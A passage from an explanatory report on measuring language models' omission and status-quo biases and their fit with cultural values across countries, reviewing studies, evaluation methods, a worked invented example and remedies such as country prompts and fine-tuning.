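| Grok 4.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
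| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

*Rates for 11 of the 13 models, from Lee and colleagues.*

The two models at the top of the table gave consistent answers less often than random choice would have. In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates of omission bias, but it contradicted itself on 29 percent of the dilemmas, mostly by choosing to act both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly three times as much omission bias as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was more consistent overall.

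### How far to trust these rates

The rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the dilemmas. They began with 680 that had no clear right answer and used GPT-5 to write two versions of each, ending up with 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered them in five roles, each based on a school of moral philosophy. One role judged actions by their total consequences, for example, and another by rules that everyone could follow. The researchers kept a dilemma only if at least one role consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the opposite.

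The dilemmas were selected to find hard choices, on the theory that difficulty encourages inaction. The results fit that theory. The eight models in the main test had an average omission rate of 0.30 on the selected dilemmas and 0.17 on a random sample of all 657. For five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, the averages were 0.17 and 0.08. The random sample also contains only ambiguous dilemmas, so the rate for ordinary moral questions could be even lower.

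The test also can't separate omission bias from the tendency to answer "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. To separate them, one could also ask the model whether to leave the deer alone while the friend waits, and whether to let the friend go ahead. "Yes" would then mean inaction, so a model with omission bias would answer "yes" to both questions, while one that favors "no" would answer "no" to both. GPT-4o, the exception to the "no" tendency in Cheung and colleagues' second study, had the lowest omission rate of all 13 models. This is consistent with the tendency to answer "no" producing much of the measured bias, though a single model is weak evidence.

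Choosing inaction twice is also not always a mistake. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against arranging it if nobody has done so. In real life, a scheduled operation is evidence that a doctor thinks the patient needs it. The friend who is about to kill the deer has also made a judgment, and the driver may have reason to respect it. To reduce this problem, the researchers never made the person about to act a boss or other superior, since a model might defer to one. Many people also believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and they could defend doing nothing in both versions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show whether action or inaction is morally better.

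### Which prompts helped

In the main test, the models could answer only "yes" or "no", with no reasoning. Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that made the models write something before answering.

| What the model had to do | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
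| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

*Averages over eight models, from Lee and colleagues.*

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by more than half, but only about half of that reduction came from models becoming consistent, and the rest came from models choosing to act both times. Llama-3.1-70B's consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.75. With the moral-principle prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's omission rate rose from 0.49 to 0.90, which raised the average for that prompt. Without this model, the two helpful prompts are about equally good, with an average omission rate of 0.11.

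The last prompt resembles the reversal test, since the model has to imagine that the default is reversed. It made the bias much worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to start with inaction when they are uncertain, and then justify the answer they have already given. Both prompts that failed required a tentative answer first, which fits this explanation.

They also checked whether stating principles explained the improvement. Of 517 cases in which a model had shown omission bias without reasoning, 270 became consistent when the model reasoned step by step, 73 switched to action bias and 174 stayed the same. The models used the language of moral principles in 61 percent of the cases that became consistent, 62 percent of those that switched to action bias and 45 percent of those that stayed the same. Stating principles may therefore move a model away from inaction without making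 its advice more consistent.

Many current models reason by default before they answer, so the results with step-by-step reasoning are probably closer to the advice people now get than the results without it.

### A preference for the new option

The deer test varies what happens if nobody acts. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested for status-quo bias itself by moving the status-quo label between two options, as in the bus network example. They gave 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Haiku, five tests in each of 200 business scenarios. The model played a manager who had to choose between the status quo and an alternative, and answered on a seven-point scale.

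The study's score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if a model prefers whichever option is labeled "status quo", negative if it prefers the other, and 0 if the label makes no difference. The average score was strongly negative, so the models tended to favor change. Most of the other 29 biases in the study were in the same direction as in people.

Favoring the new option is still a bias, because a model that picks the new option both times has recommended opposite decisions. The business setting may encourage this preference, since a manager who is considering an alternative presumably has a reason to, and business writing often praises innovation. The format may also matter. The models answered on a scale, so a tendency to say "no" could not favor the current option.

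These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer work does not settle whether the preference for change has lasted. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of the same tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but combined all 30 biases into one average. The models' answers shifted by an average of −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points between the two versions of a test, and biases in opposite directions may partly cancel out in these averages.

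The average is also hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues count a large enough shift in a model's answer between the two versions as bias, but in some of the tests an unbiased model's answer should shift. In the test for following the majority, for example, two opinions trade places while the majority label stays in place, so a model that ignores the majority will change its answer.

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the biases in two ways. When they told the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, answers to the two versions matched 4.4 percentage points less often. They also calculated the average difference between the models' internal numbers for prompts that encouraged a bias and for prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted that difference from the numbers as the models processed a prompt. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent at the best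 settings. But random changes, tested at one fixed strength, did not have a significantly different effect, so the method may work by disturbing the model in general rather than by removing a bias.

### Imitating biased people

Some studies report status-quo bias in models playing the part of a person. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people who made decisions through a chatbot preferred the options it presented as the status quo. GPT models told to act like humans reproduced this preference closely, and they exaggerated it when told to act with biases.

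These results show that models can predict a human bias, at least when the instructions don't overstate it, but they don't show that the models' own advice has the same bias. A model could correctly predict that many heirs would keep their great-uncle's investments and still advise a user in the same position to sell. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's result is also famous enough that a model may have learned it from its training text and could imitate it well from recall alone.

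To test a model's advice, researchers have to ask for it as a user would, without telling the model to play a person. The preprint of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, by Cheung and colleagues, describes prompts that ask models for advice and prompts that ask them to imitate a research participant. According to Dolan, the preference for inaction appeared across the study's prompting methods, so imitation alone does not explain it.

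## How to measure these biases across regions

Lee and colleagues published their dilemmas, including the one about the injured deer, in English, and Cheung and colleagues compared models' moral advice with that of Americans. Neither study can show whether a model would give a driver in Kenya or Korea the same advice. Translating the prompts and comparing the scores would not be enough, because a clumsy translation or an unreliable judge can produce a gap between countries even when the model treats them alike.

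### Whom a national average leaves out

Researchers first need a standard to judge a model against, such as survey answers for values or consistency for status-quo bias. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining an ability before choosing how to measure it. It separates three abilities: noticing that a question depends on culture, working out which culture applies, and answering well for that culture. A model that gives a poor answer about a typical breakfast may have failed at any of these, and a single score would not show which.

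Researchers also have to decide which people to compare the model with. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 20 times each in English, and took each model's most frequent answer. The score for one person and one question is

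1 − |a_person − a_model| / R

where R is the number of answer options. If the person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

On average, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09. Some gaps between social groups were about half that size. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and people who felt most comfortable with their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who felt least comfortable. More educated people also scored higher. But people living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than those in big cities, so the models do not simply match urban elites.

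Country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in individuals' scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics, such as education and religion, raised this to between 28 and 43 percent. More than half of the variation remained unexplained, so a Bulgarian average is a poor guide to how well a model fits any one Bulgarian. An average can also obscure differences between groups within a country. A model that scores 0.7 with half the population and 0.5 with the other half has the same average as one that scores 0.6 with everybody.

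The measure also favors cautious models, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large both tended to choose the middle, and they had the highest overall scores (0.745 and 0.708).

Simulated people cannot replace a local sample. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two open models on 42 questions from the same survey. The models captured almost nothing of individuals' attitudes, and averaging the survey answers of neighboring countries estimated a country's position better than the models did.

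### Questions from the people who live there

Outsiders may not know which biases matter in a country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an attempt to let local experts decide. IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized the challenge in late 2024, with 54 experts from nine Asian countries taking part in person and 308 people from seven countries online. The experts first named the biases that most concerned them in their own countries. India's group added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

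Participants then tried to get biased answers from four models (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and the Southeast Asian model SEA-LION) while writing as ordinary users. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that participants submitted in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 submitted online. At the in-person event, 86 percent of the accepted replies came after a single prompt. Positive questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well.

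Regional languages accounted for 69 percent of the accepted replies and English for 31 percent. Participants may have been better at eliciting biased replies in their own language, so the difference does not show that the models are twice as biased in regional languages. Participants also submitted only replies they considered biased, so the figures do not show how often ordinary questions produce biased replies. The challenge produced useful test questions, but comparing countries would require asking every model a fixed set of questions.

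In India, local people also judge the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public input on AI, designed a pilot with Microsoft Research India and Karya, which pays people across India for small data tasks. Civil society organizations contributed knowledge of local needs. The same partners launched Samiksha, an evaluation of models on health care, farming, education and law. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and 100,000 manual evaluations, but gives no scores by model or language. Samiksha therefore shows that local evaluation is possible on a large scale, but not yet how well models serve India.

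The organization also runs Weval, a platform where people without technical training can build tests. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, it worked with local groups to ask models practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. In India, the group SimPPL used Weval to test advice on maternal and reproductive health in three languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed.

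### When a translated question measures something else

Most multilingual tests still start from English. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) notes that researchers continue to translate the major global benchmarks to keep results comparable, and recommends that people check random samples of the translations.

Translated prompts need more than fluent wording. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test of two open models in ten languages, run by government AI institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and Kenya. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and concluded that names, places and literary references may need local replacements. Local law can also change the right answer. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright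 expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

Even a well-adapted question may not measure the same thing everywhere. Survey researchers describe an answer with a simple equation:

y = τ + λ · v + e

Here v is how strongly a person holds a value, λ is how strongly the question reflects that value in the person's country, τ is the answer when v is 0, and e is random error. Two countries' averages can be compared fairly only if τ and λ are the same in both, a condition called measurement invariance.

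The condition can fail for signing petitions, one of the ten topics behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Suppose people in two countries value self-expression equally, so v is 4 in both, and τ is 0 in both. If petitions are safe in one country and risky in the other, λ might be 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The average answers would then be 4 and 2, and the second country would wrongly seem to care less about self-expression. Wightman and colleagues cite research that found this kind of problem in the World Values Survey outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A short questionnaire on personal values in the European Social Survey has met the condition better.

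Tests for commercial and status-quo bias also need to be adapted to each region. An extra $700 for a flight is a few days' pay for some people and several months' pay for others. A dilemma about organ donors has a different default in the United States, where donors generally register, than in Spain, where the law presumes consent. Local writers can keep the structure of a test, such as an overpriced sponsored product, and change the details.

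Cultural difference and error are easier to tell apart when the right answer is known. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), two models generally showed more stigma toward mental illness in Chinese than in English, which could reflect attitudes in Chinese text or just unreliable answers. The models also underestimated the severity of depression when prompted in Chinese, which is an error regardless of culture.

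### Separating language from location

A question in Turkish may come from Istanbul or Berlin. To find out whether a model responds to the language or the location, researchers have to vary the two separately. They can state the location in the prompt or convey it through the internet connection. They also need prompts without any location because, as Mor-Lan and colleagues point out, naming a place hides which one the model would assume by default.

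In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) used connections in Germany, Norway, Türkiye and Estonia to ask ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers.

| Connection | Language | Most frequently named local product | Runs naming it, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Estonian | Merit Aktiva | 6 |
| Tallinn | Russian | Merit Aktiva | 4 |
| Tallinn | English | none | 0 |
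| Istanbul | Turkish | Paraşüt | 6 |
| Istanbul | English | none | 0 |
| Berlin | German | Lexware | 6 |
| Berlin | Turkish | Lexware | 5 |
| Berlin | English | Lexware | 3 |

*Selected results from Żatuchin. "Local" means from the country of the connection, and where products tied, the table gives one of them.*

Language strongly affected whether ChatGPT named local products, and where the user connected from determined which country those products came from. Turkish speakers in Berlin received answers in Turkish that mostly recommended German software. Two of the English answers in Tallinn listed only foreign products, although they included a note that Estonian tax rules favored a local one.

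The pattern did not extend to project management software, for which ChatGPT named no local product in any language. Żatuchin suggests that national regulation makes accounting different, but two categories are too few to test this. The differences between languages could also have arisen because ChatGPT searched the web and found different pages in each language. Żatuchin is affiliated with a university and a company, Rankfor.AI.

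Other studies vary both language and culture on a larger scale. *MCEval* (2025) tested models on 13 cultures in each culture's own language, in English and in the remaining languages. The choice of language affected results more on questions about bias than on questions about cultural facts. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), 13 open models made moral judgments in six languages. The models generally matched human judgments best when prompted in English, even when researchers had collected those judgments in another language.

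### Repeats, refusals and judges

ChatGPT's top recommendation changed between identical runs on four of Żatuchin's six prompts, so a single answer is weak evidence. Even six runs are not many, since a product that ChatGPT names 39 percent of the time would be absent from all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Software errors can change results by more than the bias under study. When Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsored-flight experiments, they found three errors that had produced no warning, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. If such an error affected only one language, it would look like a regional bias.

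Researchers should count refusals separately. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 20.8 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 only 1.2 percent. If a model recommends a sponsor's product in 30 of 100 replies and refuses in 40, its recommendation rate is 30 percent of all replies but 50 percent of those that answer, so researchers should report both rates. The method for detecting refusals also has to suit the language. Vij and colleagues note that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct rejections, so a search for phrases like "I can't" could miss refusals in those languages.

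An LLM judge that works well in English may be less accurate in other languages. In the institutes' test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu, but on 5 percent or less in four of the ten languages. It often accepted replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that different judges favored the same languages, giving higher scores to those with less training data. Researchers therefore need to check the judge against local raters in every language they compare.

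### Where the raters come from

Raters' own backgrounds also affect the results. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a Google DeepMind study, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records for datasets in which people had rated content as safe or harmful. Only eight datasets included both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of them, a rater's cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map improved predictions of the ratings, even after adjusting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was small, reducing the variation between raters by less than 5 percent on average. Most of the disagreement was between individuals, regardless of their zone.

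A small average effect can still matter for particular items. The researchers divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that only one quadrant would consider unsafe. If k of n raters from a quadrant call an item unsafe, the share θ of all such people who would do so has the distribution

θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The probability that a majority would call it unsafe is then P(θ > 0.5). One item was a comment insulting the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found it offensive, which gives a probability of 0.984. None of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did, which gives 0.002. If no other quadrant had enough raters, the probability that a majority would object only in the first quadrant is 0.984 × 0.998, or 0.98.

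An item counted as culturally sensitive if this probability was above 0.5, and about 10 percent of items qualified. With a threshold of 0.7, only about 3 percent did. The 10 percent figure could easily change, because an item needed only three raters per quadrant. If two of three raters in one quadrant object and none of three in another do, the probability is 0.688 × 0.938, or 0.64, so the opinions of two people can make an item count as culturally sensitive.

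Language models could not reliably predict the ratings from each quadrant, though some could help find the items on which raters from different quadrants disagree. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from all four quadrants and classifying them by the country where they were born or have lived longest. The European results suggest that raters within each country should also vary in income, education and religion.

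### Knowing the language and fitting the culture

A model might fit Danish values poorly just because its Danish is poor. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, to imagine surveying people on a topic and write down the responses. The prompts named no country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labeled each imagined response as for or against.

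For every topic, this gives the share of imagined people in favor, which the researchers compared with the share in real surveys. Their measure of cultural fit is the rank correlation between the two sets of shares. It is 1 if the topics come in the same order of popularity and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

fit = α(model) + β₁ · consistency + β₂(family, language) · ability + error

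The term α(model) is a separate starting level for each model, which allows for differences that the other terms don't capture. The regression is called "mixed effects" because it treats these levels as random draws from a normal distribution, while the β coefficients are fixed. Consistency is how closely a model's answers agree when it gets the same topics again. Ability is its average score on language benchmarks. The coefficient β₂ has a different value for each combination of model family and language. If the models in a family that were better at Danish also fit people's values better, that family's β₂ for Danish would be positive.

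For Gemma it was positive in all four languages. For the OpenAI models it was 0.11 in English and −0.19 in Dutch, and not clearly different from 0 in Danish or Portuguese. With invented values of 0.05 for the starting level, 0.4 for consistency and 0.5 for ability, and the study's estimate of 0.62 for β₁, an OpenAI model's predicted fit is

English: 0.05 + 0.62 × 0.4 + 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.35

Dutch: 0.05 + 0.62 × 0.4 − 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.20

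Raising ability would increase the first figure and lower the second, so better language ability did not reliably go with a better fit. But each family had only three models, which differed in more than language ability, so the regression cannot show that ability caused the changes.

Consistency was a stronger predictor than ability, partly because noise limits how high a correlation can go. The limit is about the square root of the product of the two measures' consistencies. If a model's consistency is 0.2 and the survey's is 0.8, the limit is √0.16, or 0.4. A low score may therefore mean that a model's answers are erratic rather than that they reflect foreign values.

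A second regression compared the models' fit with American values to their fit with local values. Five of the six models leaned toward American values in Dutch, three did in Danish and none did in Portuguese.

### Commercial and status-quo tests outside English

Some tests of product recommendations already cover languages other than English. Chu and Hou ran their skincare experiment in English and Chinese, and in both languages the models chose the real brand every time the products were identical. Giving the invented brand a slightly higher rating seems to have helped it more in Chinese, at least with Claude, which then chose it in 11 percent of English trials and 22 percent of all trials. If the two languages had equally many trials, Claude chose it in about 33 percent of the Chinese ones.

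*An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) compared Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English, and found that the dialect affected the types of restaurants that models selected. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026) collected 35,640 responses about 66 brands in twelve European languages. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) translated pairs of searches and ads to check whether models still rated the ad as equally relevant. For example, it translated a pair for a black hat into Finnish.

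These studies cover brands and relevance but not an operator's instruction to favor a sponsor. In the main sponsored-flight test by Wu and colleagues, every user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the participants in the book experiments by Salvi and colleagues all lived in the United States. There is even less evidence on inaction. Braun's tests in German and Polish covered only the tendency to answer "no". Nobody appears to have adapted either the sponsored-product test or the mirrored dilemmas for several countries and run them there.

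### A worked example

Here is an example of such a study, with invented numbers. Writers in the United States, Germany, Indonesia and Kenya, half of them from outside the big cities, each prepare 40 shopping requests for their country. In every request, the sponsor's product costs twice as much as an equivalent one. The writers also adapt 100 dilemmas, each in two mirrored versions. The researchers give the model every prompt ten times, in English, German, Indonesian or Swahili, and state the user's country. For the dilemmas, they use the most common of the ten answers.

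| Country | Sponsor's product recommended | Gap with the US | Omission bias | Gap with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | | 18 | |
| Germany | 42 | 2 (−9 to 13) | 20 | 2 (−9 to 13) |
| Indonesia | 49 | 9 (−2 to 20) | 24 | 6 (−5 to 17) |
| Kenya | 55 | 15 (4 to 26) | 26 | 8 (−3 to 19) |

*Invented results, as percentages of replies and of dilemmas. Gaps are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.*

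The 95 percent interval for Kenya's 15-point gap depends on how much the rate varies from one shopping request to another. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points in each country. The standard error of a country's average is then 25 / √40, or 3.95 points, and the standard error of the gap between two countries is √(3.95² + 3.95²), or 5.6 points. The interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 5.6, which runs from 4 to 26 points.

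Treating the 400 replies from each country as independent would give an interval of 8 to 22, which is too narrow because ten replies to a request for a phone reveal little about requests for a fridge. Repeating each request more times would make its rate more precise, but finding out whether the gap holds for shopping in general requires more different requests.

For the dilemmas, each mirrored pair either shows omission bias or does not, so the standard error of the gap between Kenya and the United States is

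√(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 100) = 0.058

The interval, 8 ± 11 points, includes 0, so the model may be no more inclined toward inaction in Kenya. If the rates stayed the same, the researchers would need just over 200 dilemmas per country for the interval to exclude 0.

Kenya's result for shopping combines the effects of language and location. To separate them, the researchers also test English with users in Kenya and Swahili with users in the United States.

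| Language | User in the United States | User in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 43 |
| Swahili | 52 | 55 |

*Percentage of replies recommending the sponsor's product, with invented numbers.*

Switching from English to Swahili adds 12 points in either country, and moving the user to Kenya adds 3 in either language. Most of the gap would therefore affect Kenyans who write in Swahili but not those who write in English.

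Finally, Kenyan raters check the judge. Suppose they find that it flags every Swahili reply that recommends the sponsor's product, but also 10 percent of those that do not, and that it makes no mistakes in English. If t is the true rate for Swahili speakers in Kenya, then t + 0.1 × (1 − t) = 0.55, so t is 0.50. The gap with the United States shrinks from 15 points to 10, and its interval now runs from −2 to 22, so a regional difference that had looked clear could be due to chance.

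## Ways to reduce the biases, and whether models should adopt local values

For several biases, the goal of a remedy is clear. If Kenyans who write in Swahili got worse shopping advice, as in the invented study, the advice would need to improve, because an overpriced phone is a bad buy in any country. Asking for a neutral table reduced sponsored picks, step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias, and web search narrowed the gap in facts about rich and poor countries. With values, people disagree about what the model should say.

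| Remedy | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country in the prompt | One conversation or product | Almost free, but can produce stereotypes |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | The model's weights | Cheap for small models, but can make them fit other groups worse |
| Building a regional model | The training text and often the developer | Expensive, and the model is usually smaller than the leading ones |
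| Writing a constitution with the public | The principles used in post-training | A standing committee and repeated training |

*Four remedies for a lean in values.*

### Naming a country in the prompt

After placing the GPT models on the map of cultural values, Tao and colleagues repeated the questions, this time telling each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to those of real people for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance from the real answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57 map units.

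Jordan gained most visibly, with its distance from GPT-4o falling from 4.10 to 0.36, while Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Both changes would make sense if the model's picture of every country were about 1.5 units off, because using that picture would help a country four units from the default and hurt one that the default already fits. This doesn't explain why Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94, so GPT-4o's picture of Taiwan must be unusually inaccurate.

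In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tried the same remedy on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave the models Hofstede's questionnaire and added up the differences between each model's scores and each country's on the questionnaire's six dimensions. Naming the country reduced the total difference across the six countries tested for seven of the eight models. It fell by about a quarter for DeepSeek-V3.1 but rose for Llama 3.1. The prompts for France failed, since every model asked to answer as a French person scored closer to the United States than to France. These distances are rough, because one or two questions produced most of the variation in each dimension.

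In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) found that naming a culture in the prompt brought models' answers closer to that culture's values than writing in the local language did. They gave ten models 63 questions in 11 languages, with and without a cultural perspective in the prompt. Combining the two methods worked no better than naming the culture in English, and the models still leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

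The wording matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four newer models, covering 12 countries plus French-speaking Canada. Their measure is

improvement = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Here H is the distribution of people's answers, B is the model's answer when the prompt is in English and names no country, R is its answer to the new prompt, and d is a distance from 0 to 1.

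| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from ..." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

*Average improvement in fit, from Wedgwood and colleagues.*

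GPT-5.4's average distance without a country was 0.343, and even asking for a prediction removed only about a fifth of it. Some distance would always remain, because the model gave a single answer while people in a population give different ones. If 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no, the best single answer is still 0.4 away. The second row is closest to ordinary use, in which someone mentions where they live and asks a question. Only Gemini improved by more than a little in that row, and it also left about a fifth of those questions unanswered.

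### How a country label produces a stereotype

Naming a country makes a model more likely to write what its training text associates with that country. People tend to write about what makes a place distinctive, and much of the English text about Japan comes from foreigners, who would rarely mention that Japanese office workers like free evenings. When Luther and Brown asked models for Japanese answers, the answers gave little importance to free time, less than real Japanese respondents do, and were surprisingly strict about following company rules.

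The newer models show a similar pattern. Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest gains on well-known contrasts, above all on religion, and the smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science.

Even an accurate label, such as a user's nationality, describes only what is typical of a group. If a model is told only that a user is Egyptian, it may assume that the user is religious. That guess would usually be right, but it would be wrong for a secular student in Cairo.

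### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so users need not describe their country each time. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried it on the groups that two small models fitted worst. They described 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, using survey data from China, Slovakia and the United States, and asked the models to answer for each group how important God is in their life, from 1 to 10. The error is

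W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)| / 9, for k from 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower. If everyone in a group answers 10 and the model always answers 7, the two shares differ by 1 at k = 7, 8 and 9, so W is 3/9, or 0.33.

The Polish model Bielik did worst on five groups of Americans. Its answers for men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education were nearly all 5, while 37 percent of the real men answered 10. The researchers trained Bielik on 1,180 answers that such groups had given to questions unrelated to religion. The training took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterward, the error for the five groups was lower by an average of 16.8 percent.

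The model's error for Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2 percent. Across all the groups that the training had not targeted, the change was not statistically significant, because the model improved for Slovaks as it got worse for Chinese people. After the training, the five groups with the highest error were all older Chinese people.

Czolgowski and Iyasele take the improvement as a sign that Bielik learned patterns of American opinion that carry over to religion. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher ratings for every group. That would improve its fit for Americans and Slovaks, who rate God's importance at 6 to 7 on average, and worsen it for Chinese people, whose average is 2.8. The same training made Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B fit four of its five Chinese target groups worse. Because the study covers only two models and one survey question, it is better evidence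 that fine-tuning can make a model less accurate for some groups without anyone noticing than that it usually does.

### Closer to the average, with fewer opinions

Training a model on data from many countries at once could avoid favoring one of them, but it may create a different problem. For *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions as particular people, such as a married Nigerian woman with a given education and social class. The study measured alignment, which is how closely a model's answers match those of the real people on a scale from 0 to 100, and diversity, which is how much its answers differ between people from different countries.

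Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity collapsed.

| Measure | Before | After | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Percentage of answers matching the most common human choice | 38.5 to 41.6 | 45.8 to 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Number of different options chosen | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

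*Ranges over six models and two sets of training data, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The last row means that the tuned models often gave everyone the same answer. For example, 53.8 percent of people said they somewhat trusted people of another nationality, but nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

A model can score better on alignment by ignoring minority opinions. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question, and the model cannot tell which people they are. If it always says yes, it matches 60 percent of them. If it says yes 60 percent of the time, as the population does, it matches only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who selects models by this score will therefore tend to pick one that never gives the minority's answer.

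This loss of diversity may be avoidable. Among the tuned models, those with higher alignment were not reliably less diverse, which suggests that the training method matters. Zhang and colleagues used only one method, with data from 20 people per country, and tested no models larger than 9 billion weights. A developer could also score the whole distribution of answers, so that a model could no longer get the best score by always saying yes.

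Developers could also collect ratings of answers that differ in values. *Value Drifts* found that such ratings are uncommon in standard training data. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people evaluated sets of four answers that deliberately differed, such as in how individualist or collectivist they were. Its survey used only 60 prompts, so a developer would need many more to cover what people ask.

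### What regional models gain

Governments and companies have built models for particular languages and regions, such as SEA-LION for Southeast Asia and Jais for Arabic. They seem worth building because they learn from more local text. In the test of Arabic names and dishes, models trained only on Arabic mostly did better than multilingual ones, but still did not do well.

There is little evidence that regional models have an advantage on survey values. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three small regional models with the four large ones. The table shows how well they predicted the answers of people from the country.

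| Language | Regional model | Its improvement | Range for the four large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Jais-2-8B | −0.022 | 0.036 to 0.121 |
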